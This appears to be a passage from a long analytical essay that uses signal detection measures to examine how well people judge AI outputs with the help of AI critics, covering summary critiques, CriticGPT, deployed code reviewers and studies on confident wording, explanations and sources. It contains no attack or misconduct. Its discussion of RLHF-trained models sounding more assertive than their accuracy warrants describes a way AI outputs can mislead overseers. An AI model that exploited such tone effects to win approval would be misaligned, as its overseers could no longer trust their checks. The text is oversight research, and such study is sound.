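Saunders and colleagues had no set of summaries known to be flawless. The honest human-written ones came closest, but some contained mistakes. One placed two golf-course workers at a "court". The unassisted labeler gave it 7 out of 7 with no critiques, while the assisted labeler caught the error. Another honest summary said that asynchronous programming is one of the methods Python uses to run several tasks at once. The unassisted labeler gave this one 7 out of 7 too, but the assisted labeler called it a "major" omission that the summary didn't explain how the method works. The golf-course critique identifies a real error, while the programming one may just reflect a higher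 standard. A simple count of faulted honest summaries would include both without distinguishing them.

The missing rate matters more here because the model always produced critiques. In a separate test, it criticised a summary that listed three ways to accompany a choral work, partly for not explaining "a cappella". A labeler rejected all of the critiques, but the model had given this one a helpfulness score of 0.505. Someone who trusted the model a little more might have accepted it.

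### What the validity checks support

Saunders and colleagues recognised that they could not distinguish a good critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one. They therefore asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge whether each critique was valid and whether it covered the intended flaw. These judges knew the texts well, but they belonged to the same pool of labelers and were assessing criticism of their own work. They judged only critiques of the misleading summaries. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that assisted labelers found "50% more flaws" in model-written summaries, but the paper reports no comparable check of the critiques of those summaries. The labeler who submitted each critique also rated its severity, and the largest increase was in minor critiques.

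The checks do show that the help led labelers to real flaws. Valid critiques per misleading summary rose by 0.34, about three standard errors. A labeler who only complained more would also be unlikely to find a specific, well-hidden mistake. In one misleading summary, the writer had inserted a claim that the subject moved into a silver bus. The unassisted labeler wrote only that the summary misconstrued some details, while the assisted labeler identified the claim about the bus.

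The published figures imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary, an increase of roughly 70%. The share of critiques that were valid stayed about the same (73% and 71%), but the total number of critiques rose. The steady share therefore doesn't rule out that labelers became more prone to false alarms.

If labelers made invalid complaints about flawless summaries as often as about misleading ones, and critiques were scattered randomly across summaries, unassisted labelers would fault 57% of misleading summaries and 20% of flawless ones. Assisted labelers would fault 74% and 32%. d′ would barely change, from 1.0 to 1.1, while c would rise from −0.32 to 0.10. If the help did not increase complaints about flawless summaries, d′ would instead rise to about 1.5. The validity checks are compatible with both outcomes.

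The argument for improved discrimination is stronger at the level of individual flaws. People who become more willing to report suspected flaws usually add weaker suspicions, so the share of valid reports should have fallen, but it hardly did. However, that share has a standard error of several points in each condition, so a fall of ten points could have gone unnoticed. The checks suggest that labelers got better at finding flaws rather than reporting them indiscriminately, but they don't establish that labelers got better at telling flawed summaries from flawless ones.

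The share of critiques that are false can rise while the number of false ones falls. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on clean copies of scientific papers and defined the "false-positive rate" as the share of a reviewer's flags that were clearly false. When GPT-5.5 received a more structured prompt for reviewing machine-learning papers, its false flags fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so this rate rose from 9% to 13%.

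### Ratings and comparisons

Assisted labelers were harsher, and may have been right to be, giving model-written summaries an average rating of 4.9 rather than 5.6. Whether they also discriminated better depends on whether the help widened the gap between their ratings of good and bad summaries.

Saunders and colleagues print the ratings for ten of their questions. Unassisted labelers gave the honest summaries an average of 5.4 and the misleading ones 3.5. Assisted labelers gave them 4.9 and 3.2, so both averages fell and the gap narrowed from 1.9 to 1.7. One assisted labeler rated a summary 7 out of 7 while reporting a critical error in it, and may have misread the scale. Excluding that question, the gap is 2.0 without assistance and 2.1 with it. These ratings look more like increased strictness than better discrimination, but ten questions are too few to settle this, and the researchers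 printed only cases in which every assisted labeler had used a model critique.

Finding a flaw also doesn't always change the rating. One misleading summary said that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents offences by "judges", which the text did not support. The assisted labeler found this error. The unassisted labeler missed it but complained about two omissions, and both rated the summary 5 out of 7. Because labelers can miss the intended flaw and still mark a summary down, the 73% and 55% calculated above probably overstate how often people approved misleading summaries.

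Early in the project, Saunders and colleagues tried a test that avoids the criterion, in which labelers chose the better of two answers. They took the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct choice. Human-written critiques improved labelers' accuracy significantly, but model-written ones produced only small gains, within the noise. The researchers dropped the test because it needed too much labelling to detect an effect. It was also biased against assistance, since an assisted labeler who noticed something that all five people had missed would be marked wrong. The result is weak evidence that any gain in discrimination was small.

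### What the released data could settle

OpenAI released the assistance data, including the critiques that labelers saw and wrote, their ratings and the intended flaws. An analyst could use each point on the seven-point rating scale as a cutoff, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did with news ratings, and plot ROC curves for honest against misleading summaries with and without critiques. This would show whether the critiques helped labelers tell the two kinds of summary apart, regardless of how lenient they were. With only around 100 summaries of each kind, the analysis could miss a moderate improvement.

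It would still not measure how often labelers fault flawless summaries. For that, outside readers would have to check the honest summaries against the texts, which is hard to do reliably. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators reviewed errors suggested by a language model and found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent. One explanation, from Zhang, Feng and Zhou's *Averaging Bias* (2026), is that people tend to call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are, even if one is wrong.

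Such mislabelling makes careful judges look less accurate than they are. Suppose assisted labellers fault 60% of flawed summaries and 20% of flawless ones, for a d′ of 1.10. If a quarter of the summaries counted as flawless have flaws, the labellers will appear to fault 30% of flawless summaries, and their measured d′ will drop to 0.78.

### Later studies with both rates

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, come closest to supplying the missing rate. They collected 96 AI-written summaries of short stories and had three groups judge them. One group of freelancers checked each sentence without help. Three of the researchers acted as experts and discussed their disagreements. Another group of freelancers first read possible errors suggested by GPT-4. Taking the sentence-checkers' labels as correct gives these figures for the other two groups:

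| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI help | 69% | 31% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 41% | 17% | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The assisted freelancers accepted fewer flawed summaries than the experts did, but they also rejected most of the good ones. They were clearly stricter than the experts, with a difference in c of nearly three standard errors. The difference in d′ could easily be due to chance. But the groups differed in skill and procedure as well as in AI help, so we can't isolate the effect of the suggestions from the table.

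The sentence-checkers had also missed real errors. Subbiah and colleagues merged the three groups' findings, after removing mistaken complaints by the assisted group, and ended up with 60 unfaithful summaries instead of 35. By this standard, the assisted freelancers caught 50 of the 60 but also faulted 15 of the 36 faithful ones. About 77% of the summaries they rejected really were flawed, close to the 71% of critiques that were valid in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, yet they wrongly rejected 42% of the faithful summaries. (The merged labels can't give a fair hit rate for the other two groups, because they count every complaint from those groups as correct.)

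In one of the mistaken rejections, GPT-4's critique misled the freelancers. A summary called a character named Hope a victim of a curse. The critique was that the curse had been aimed at Hope's father, and the freelancers agreed. But in the story, Hope clearly suffered from it too.

Other studies supply parts of the comparison. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct assessments, which gives a d′ of 1.13 and a c of −0.72. These figures measure how well people check an AI judge, not whether an AI critic improves their judgement. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studies code rather than summaries, and reports of nonexistent bugs provide a measure of false alarms.

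Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did compare people with and without help, on sentences labelled accurate or inaccurate. Showing people the AI's search results and evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, but did not change it significantly when the verdict was wrong. These results show how far people relied on the AI appropriately, but calculating H and F requires dividing the results by whether the sentence itself was accurate. The researchers had those labels, so they could calculate both rates.

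A direct test would give similar people flawed and flawless versions of the same summaries, with and without critiques. *RPCBench* (2026) uses such pairs to test language models, with 400 requests that contain a false premise and 400 matched requests that don't. The models detected 49% of the false premises and wrongly objected to only 0.55% of the clean requests, so they weren't detecting false premises by objecting indiscriminately. Saunders and colleagues' dataset includes some suitable pairs. In five of the ten printed questions, the misleading summary is the honest one with a small change, such as the added silver bus.

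## Model-written critiques of code

A reviewer who lists flaws may also list flaws that aren't there. McAleese and colleagues measured both real and invented bugs when they trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code. They compared its critiques with those of ChatGPT, of people, and of people working with CriticGPT. The summary-critique experiment had no equivalent of the rate of invented bugs, which can help distinguish better detection from a greater readiness to report bugs.

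### Planted bugs and rated critiques

Contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT's training inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for models in particular. A second test set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed. These were less severe and easier to spot than the inserted bugs.

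Contractors then saw four critiques of the same program side by side, with a description of the known bug. They were not shown who had written each critique. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the bug, whether it was comprehensive (left out no clear and severe problem), whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it contained a fake problem. They also rated its overall quality.

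The people who wrote critiques reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. In the human-model teams, the form already contained CriticGPT's critique, and the person could keep, edit, delete or add comments.

McAleese and colleagues print these results for ChatGPT's own mistakes, with margins of about one standard error:

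| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8 ± 2.3% |
| People with CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4 ± 2.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7 ± 3.1% |

On the planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time. These percentages measure preference for a whole critique, which can reflect the bugs it caught, the problems it made up and its style. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the result in the second row as people with AI help outperforming those without it 60% of the time, which is easy to misread as a gain in accuracy.

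The paper shows the catch and invention rates only as bar charts, but its text gives their order. Both models caught many more planted bugs than people did, and CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. People invented the fewest problems and ChatGPT the most. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT and invented fewer problems than it did, though more than people working alone.

### Why these rates are not H and F

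As with the summaries, the catch rate is roughly 1 − F, but the invention rate is not 1 − H, because the researchers counted inventions in critiques of buggy code and H must be measured on working code. A reviewer who invents problems in buggy code might invent more or fewer in working code.

Each program with a planted bug had an original version without it, so reviews of the originals would have given the hit rate, H, if someone had first checked that the originals worked.

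A critique can also both catch a bug and raise a false or trivial complaint. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, which the task had not ruled out. Such a critique counts towards both the rate of caught bugs and the rate of false or trivial complaints, whereas a rater judging a whole program either approves or rejects it.

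Critique length is a further problem because each extra claim is another chance both to catch the bug and to invent one. Suppose each claim independently has a 20% chance of identifying the known bug and a 10% chance of containing an invented one. The last column shows the result of treating the two rates as if they came from separate buggy and clean programs.

| Claims per critique | Catches the bug | Invents a bug | Apparent d′ |
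|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 36% | 19% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 59% | 34% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 83% | 57% | 0.79 |

The apparent d′ nearly doubles although the claims are no better. It is fairer to compare critics at the same invention rate. Suppose a second critic's claims each had a 30% chance of finding the bug and the same 10% chance of inventing one. With four claims, it would catch 76% of bugs, compared with 59% for the first critic, and both would have an invention rate of 34%.

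### A search that trades catches against inventions

McAleese and colleagues found the same pattern in their real critiques: those that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug and more likely to include a nitpick. They controlled the balance with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which works without retraining the critic:

1. The critic reads a question and the code that answers it. The procedure forces the critic to quote part of the code and comment on what is wrong there.
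2. Repeated sampling produces critiques with different numbers of quoted passages. The researchers used 28 samples per program.
3. A reward model trained on contractors' rankings scores the critiques.
4. The procedure adds a bonus for length, so a critique's total is its reward score plus m times its number of quoted passages.
5. The critique with the highest total wins.

For example, suppose a short critique has two quoted passages and a reward score of 1.0, while a long one has five passages and a score of 0.4. With m at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique is chosen. The totals are equal at m = 0.2, and above that the long critique is chosen. With m at 0.3, for instance, the short critique totals 1.6 and the long one 1.9.

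The researchers tried four values of m, corresponding to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique length. The standard version of CriticGPT uses the 50th percentile and quotes four passages on average. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, the settings that produced more comprehensive critiques also produced more invented problems and nitpicks.

This resembles an ROC curve, because raising m is like lowering the threshold for reporting a problem. If one critic is more comprehensive than another at the same rate of spurious claims, it is on a better curve.

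The plot can't be used to calculate d′, though. Its axes are Elo scores, which McAleese and colleagues derived from how often each kind of critique won a direct comparison on the attribute in question. The scores rank the critics, but the distances between them are not in units of d′. The plot also combines invented problems with nitpicks, which may be true but trivial, so two critics with the same score could invent different numbers of bugs.

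### Which gains lie on a better curve

A critic that catches more bugs and makes fewer spurious claims must be on a better ROC curve. If both rates rise or both fall, the critic could simply have moved along the same curve.

| Comparison | Known bugs or comprehensiveness | Spurious claims | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT with search, against ChatGPT | Higher | Lower | Better curve |
| CriticGPT without search, against a ChatGPT with similar training compute | Higher | Lower | Better curve |
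| CriticGPT without search, against the full ChatGPT, on ChatGPT's own mistakes | Lower | Lower | Not separable |
| CriticGPT with a larger length bonus | Higher | Higher | Along one curve |
| CriticGPT against people | Higher | Higher | Not separable |
| Team against CriticGPT | About the same | Lower | Better curve |
| Team against people alone | Higher | Higher | Not separable |

The second row is the best evidence that training on critiques improved discrimination, because the full ChatGPT had far more data and compute than the research models. McAleese and colleagues attribute the less comprehensive critiques in the third row partly to that difference in compute and partly to a more conservative critic. The first row combines the effects of training and search, although they report that adding their reward models to ChatGPT worked less well.

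The team's advantage over CriticGPT seems to come from selective deletion. People often removed some of the model's comments and less often added new ones. If they had deleted comments at random, they would have lost real bugs too. In the invented example, cutting a critique from four claims to three at random lowers the catch rate from 59% to 49% and the invention rate from 34% to 27%. The real teams cut inventions while catching about as many bugs as the model, so people must have recognised some of the false claims. Randomly alternating between human and model reviews wouldn't produce this result either, because it would lower the catch rate towards the human level.

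It is harder to tell whether the critic made people more discerning than they were alone. McAleese and colleagues think unassisted contractors did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes lacked knowledge of particular programming libraries and some bugs were hard to spot. The short reviews may reflect a strict standard for reporting a problem, in which case people might have caught more bugs, and invented more, if asked for longer lists. The study didn't vary how many comments unassisted people wrote, so we can't plot a curve for them and compare the team with it.

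The measurement of spurious claims is also less reliable than that of catches. Raters agreed much more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks.

### Did critiques improve people's verdicts?

Better critiques need not produce better verdicts. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a model's invented problems.

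In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids the criterion. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code, and some saw model critiques of both solutions. This is the most direct test of whether critiques improved people's discrimination, and they gave no significant help. But the critic was an early version without the search procedure. The researchers had also sampled many solutions to get convincing failures, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

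Another experiment looks more favourable. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

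These percentages describe different sets of answers, because the critic selected the first set. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that a second rater would have marked down anyway, selection alone would raise 6% to 24%. If it flagged nearly all of them, the critiques must have made people find more flaws or judge more strictly. Without an independent check of the answers, we can't tell how many of the lower ratings were deserved.

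### Adding correct programs

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) included the clean programs that McAleese and colleagues left out, though its reviewers were all models. Jin and Chen paired correct and buggy solutions to the same programming tasks and asked five models whether each solution met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

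The published error rates convert directly into H and F. These are the results for two of the models on 164 pairs from the HumanEval benchmark:

| Model and prompt | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-flash, verdict only | 74.4% | 8.5% | 2.03 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, with explanation and fix | 65.9% | 5.5% | 2.01 | 0.59 |
| Claude-4.5-sonnet, verdict only | 73.8% | 2.4% | 2.61 | 0.67 |
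| Claude-4.5-sonnet, with explanation and fix | 64.0% | 0.6% | 2.86 | 1.07 |

Asking for a fix made both models stricter. Gemini's d′ barely changed. Claude's rose a little, but the increase depends on Claude accepting one buggy program instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o changed more. Its H fell from 73.8% to 26.8%, and its F fell from 2.4% to zero. With the log-linear correction for zero counts, d′ drops from 2.55 to 2.13. But a true F of 0.08% would be enough to keep d′ at 2.55, and a sample of 164 programs is too small to distinguish that from zero. A study that used only buggy programs would have shown that GPT-4o caught every bug, but not that it now rejected almost three-quarters of the correct programs.

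Longer prompts don't always have this effect. When Mistral-Small had to explain its verdicts, it became more lenient on the same benchmark, with H rising from 64.1% to 68.9% and F from 6.7% to 14.6%.

### Choosing a threshold for deployed reviewers

Companies now run AI reviewers on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The developers of these reviewers usually describe the balance in terms of recall, the share of real bugs that a reviewer catches, and precision, the share of its comments that are right. Recall corresponds to the catch rate, but precision also depends on how many bugs the code contains.

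OpenAI chose to give up some recall for precision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They want a comment's expected benefit to exceed the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. If P is the chance that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves when correct, V the cost of checking it and A the damage from a false alarm, the reviewer should comment only when:

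P > (V + A) / (S + A)

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then comment when it is at least 29% sure that the comment is correct. If a correct comment would save only 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 80%. The reviewer is setting its criterion by the time each outcome saves or wastes, much as an ideal observer does in signal detection theory.

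In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes the number of issues to report as the most basic "knob" on such a system. Telling GPT-5 to report everything raises recall and lowers precision, and telling it to report only serious, certain bugs does the opposite. Both instructions move the same model along its curve. For automated checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there.

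Some of OpenAI's later gains reflect better discrimination. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole code repository and special supporting software, had higher precision and recall than GPT-5. Giving GPT-5 itself the repository and the ability to run code also helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) says only that engineers found GPT-5-Codex's comments less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. A stricter threshold could produce that result without any improvement in discrimination.

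Deployment figures are harder to interpret. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on human-written changes. The reviewer may be worse at judging Codex's code, but its precision would also be lower if that code contained fewer bugs.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI reviewer. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That would rule out mere fault-finding as the explanation for the increase if engineers marked every error, but they may ignore some bad comments without marking them. Anthropic also gives no miss rate, so its figures aren't enough to place the reviewer on an ROC curve. Even an error rate of 1% per finding would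 mean that about 7% of reviews with seven or eight findings contain at least one incorrect finding.

### Recent benchmarks

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of length by counting only a reviewer's top five comments. Its benchmark uses bugs that people confirmed and fixed in real projects. On 1,000 open-source tasks, the best reviewer's catch rate rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, over five months of 2026. Reviews growing past five comments can't explain that gain. But a reviewer that always makes five comments still has an advantage over one that comments only when confident, and the benchmark has no false-alarm rate that would reveal this. The size of the gain makes better discrimination likely but doesn't establish how much discrimination improved.

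*OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports both precision and recall for several reviewers on AACR-Bench, which combines human review comments with model-written ones that people have checked. We can use precision and recall to calculate how many comments matched no known issue for every 100 issues in the answer key.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | Unmatched comments per 100 known issues |
|---|---|---|---|
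| Codex | 5% | 28% | 13 |
| OpenCodeReview, several models | 12–20% | 25–38% | 20–60 |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.8 Opus | 13% | 16% | 68 |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% | 260–390 |

At its highest recall, OpenCodeReview found more known issues than Claude Code with Claude 4.8 Opus and made fewer unmatched comments, so it was on a better curve for this benchmark. The versions of Claude Code in the last row can't be ranked against it in the same way, because they found more issues but made several times as many unmatched comments. OpenCodeReview might have found as many issues if it had made as many comments.

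A comment that matches nothing in the answer key isn't necessarily false, since the key may be incomplete. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates valid suggestions from noise, meaning comments that are wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. In its tests, pressing a reviewer to look again for missed bugs also increased the noise. Even experts can struggle to tell valid suggestions from noise. Trębacz recalls dismissing a Codex comment and discovering after an hour's work that it was right.

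None of these benchmarks measures how well people judge code with a reviewer's help. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received model-written reviews found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The reviews didn't save them time or make them more confident. A stricter criterion would produce extra minor findings, though the reviews may also have drawn attention to real minor flaws.

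When a reviewer flags nothing, people's criterion can shift in the other direction. Trębacz has seen developers rely on a clean review as a sign that code is safe. Some extra leniency is justified. If 20% of changes contain a serious bug, and a reviewer flags 72% of those and 10% of the clean ones, only about 7% of the unflagged changes contain a serious bug. But if people also find it hard to see the bugs that the reviewer missed, their d′ on the unflagged changes will be lower at the same time as they become more willing to approve.

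## Assertive wording, explanations and debates shown to human judges

An experiment yields both H and F if the same people judge right and wrong answers under the same conditions. Several experiments on what makes an answer convincing use this design or something close to it. They can test whether explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, which would be a leniency shift, and whether sources or an opposing debater help people tell the two apart.

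### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) investigated whether people miss more errors in text that sounds confident. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction made some outputs cautious, some assertive, some simple and some complex, and a baseline group had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs and could look up facts while doing so.

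The instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models made. For example, when someone asked how to make sloe gin, one model told to be cautious said it didn't know much about the drink and described ordinary gin instead. Hosking and colleagues therefore marked 300 of the outputs themselves and treated their marks as expert labels.

The first two columns of figures show the share of outputs, excluding refusals, marked as containing a factual error. The last two columns are calculations, explained below.

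| Wording | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by experts | H and F if d′ is always 1 | F and d′ if H is always 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 95%, 75% | 57%, 1.87 |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 98%, 86% | 87%, 0.94 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 99%, 93% | 97%, 0.14 |

If an unmarked output counts as approved, the crowdworkers approved nearly everything. Even if all their marks were right, they caught only 2.2 of the 24.6 errors in every 100 assertive outputs, so F was at least 91%. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 79% for baseline outputs and 43% for cautious ones.

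These are only bounds, because the published rates don't show how often crowdworkers and experts marked the same output. The last two columns give two interpretations that fit the data. Crowdworkers may have had a d′ of 1 throughout and become more lenient as the wording became more assertive. Or they may have approved 98% of correct outputs throughout, and their discrimination fell almost to zero on the assertive ones. In both interpretations, the criterion falls from about −1.1 or −1.2 for cautious outputs to −2.0 for assertive ones. The figures therefore support a shift toward leniency, but they don't show whether discrimination also fell.

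The shift is reasonably secure. Excluding refusals, the study probably had about 230 cautious outputs and close to 300 assertive ones, so the difference between 7.1% and 2.2% is around 2.6 standard errors. The crowdworkers also had no good reason to trust the assertive outputs more, since the experts found more errors in them. Complex wording had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers marked 5.1% of the simple outputs and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the experts' rate also fell, from 25.0% to 18.6%.

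The expert labels are the weakest part of the comparison. The percentages are consistent with 6 wrong outputs out of 48 for cautious wording, 12 out of 59 for the baseline and 14 out of 57 for assertive wording, so a few changed labels would matter. The experts were also the researchers, who had expectations about the results and don't describe their labels as strictly unbiased. If they marked errors too readily and the true baseline rate was 10%, the minimum F there would fall from 79% to 57%. Hosking and colleagues released their data, so someone could match the two sets of marks output by output. But with only about a dozen wrong outputs per condition, each d′ would have a standard error of about 0.6.

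Another result from Hosking and colleagues helps explain why tone affects judgements of fact. In an earlier test, they paired some outputs with a different question from the one the model had answered. Crowdworkers rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and contradictions in them, although neither depends on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error. If so, anything that improves that impression, including a confident tone, will make false statements look truer.

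This matters for RLHF because people also rated assertive outputs higher for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other four models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models also differed in other ways.

### Explanations make people agree, and sources help them discriminate

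*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates for a later experiment. In it, 308 American adults answered factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw a reply from a fictional AI system called Theta before answering. They could open links in the reply but were not supposed to search for themselves.

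Each participant answered eight questions. Theta was right on four and wrong on four. In each set of four, one reply gave only an answer, one added an explanation, one added three links to sources, and one added both. The researchers assigned these formats to questions at random and didn't tell participants how often Theta was right. GPT-4o had written the explanations for both right and wrong answers from the same prompt, which asked why a given answer was correct.

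Here H is the share of people who agreed with Theta when it was right, and F is the share who agreed when it was wrong. Each rate comes from 308 judgements.

| Theta's reply | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
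| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations made raters more lenient. Averaged over replies with and without sources, they lowered c by 0.24, more than four standard errors, and raised d′ by only 0.06, about half a standard error. Unequal variances wouldn't change this conclusion much. If apparent quality varied 25% more among right answers than among wrong ones, a threshold shift of this size would alter the computed d′ by only about 0.05.

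Sources, by contrast, raised d′ by 0.38 on average, or 3.4 standard errors, and hardly changed c. People agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, which a change of threshold cannot produce. However, the rise in agreement with right answers, taken alone, is small enough to be chance.

These calculations ignore differences between people and between questions, but Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that allows for both. In a regression on agreement, a change in discrimination appears as an interaction: a feature affects agreement with right answers differently from agreement with wrong ones. They found such an interaction for sources, with a coefficient of 0.83 in logistic units. Dividing by about 1.7 converts this to 0.49 on the d′ scale, the same as the difference between the "answer only" and "with sources" rows. They reported no significant interaction of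 this kind for explanations.

They did report an interaction when they analysed accuracy instead of agreement. Explanations helped people when Theta was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Anything that makes people agree more will raise their accuracy on Theta's right answers and lower it on its wrong ones, so a pure leniency shift produces the same interaction, even though it can look like a change in discrimination.

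People also rated how well each reply justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. The averages and standard deviations of these ratings give da, the alternative to d′ that allows for unequal variances, which provides a check on discrimination that doesn't depend on a threshold.

| Theta's reply | Rating when right | Rating when wrong | da |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2.58 | 2.81 | −0.12 |
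| With explanation | 5.52 | 5.51 | 0.01 |
| With sources | 4.45 | 3.90 | 0.26 |
| With both | 5.99 | 5.44 | 0.35 |

Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised the ratings by almost three points, whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding sources raised discrimination (da) by about 0.36, with or without an explanation. This pattern closely matches the one for agreement, although a good justification isn't the same as a correct answer.

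### Why discrimination started below zero

With no explanation or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues wanted people to need Theta's help, so they tested 32 questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Most people therefore started with a mistaken belief that matched Theta's wrong answer.

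Sources thus helped mostly by removing a handicap. A d′ of 0.15 is only 1.4 standard errors above zero, so people with sources may still have been no better than chance at knowing when to trust Theta. Explanations might help more on other questions, such as those where people know enough about the subject to notice a false step. The questions used here gave them little opportunity to do that.

A smaller study by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of how much the questions matter. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, with as many follow-up messages as they liked. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and 9 of 13 when it was wrong, so d′ was about 1.4 and c about −1.2. The standard error of d′ was nearly 0.6 because there were so few wrong replies, but d′ was still clearly above zero. The leniency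 was partly justified, because ChatGPT was right about 70% of the time.

### Contradictions and unopened links

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

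This F has no matching H, because none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. With the average H for replies with explanations (79%), d′ is about −0.16 when the wrong explanations are consistent and 0.29 when they contradict themselves. But the comparison rests on three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those less plausible to begin with.

Even so, the result fits the suggestion that d′ fell in Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiment partly because the trained model's wrong arguments contained fewer internal contradictions. Kim and colleagues point out that contradictions may have little effect in long or technical answers, where people are less likely to notice them.

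The benefit of sources also depended on what people did with them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

| Sources | Judgements | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None offered | 1,232 | 72.7% | 80.5% | −0.26 | −0.73 |
| Offered but not opened | 914 | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 | −0.68 |
| Opened | 318 | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 | −0.62 |

Discrimination was much better when people opened a link, and the criterion c was about the same. Those who opened a link still agreed with a wrong answer 63% of the time. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful in general. They also spent about twice as long on the question. An experiment that required some people to open the links would show how much of the difference comes from reading them.

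Kim and colleagues took the sources from the search engine Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate, so a careful reader could often use them to catch a mistake. Invented or irrelevant links might work more like explanations. Several participants wrote that they found answers more credible simply because sources were included, which would raise H and F together.

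### One adviser, honest or dishonest

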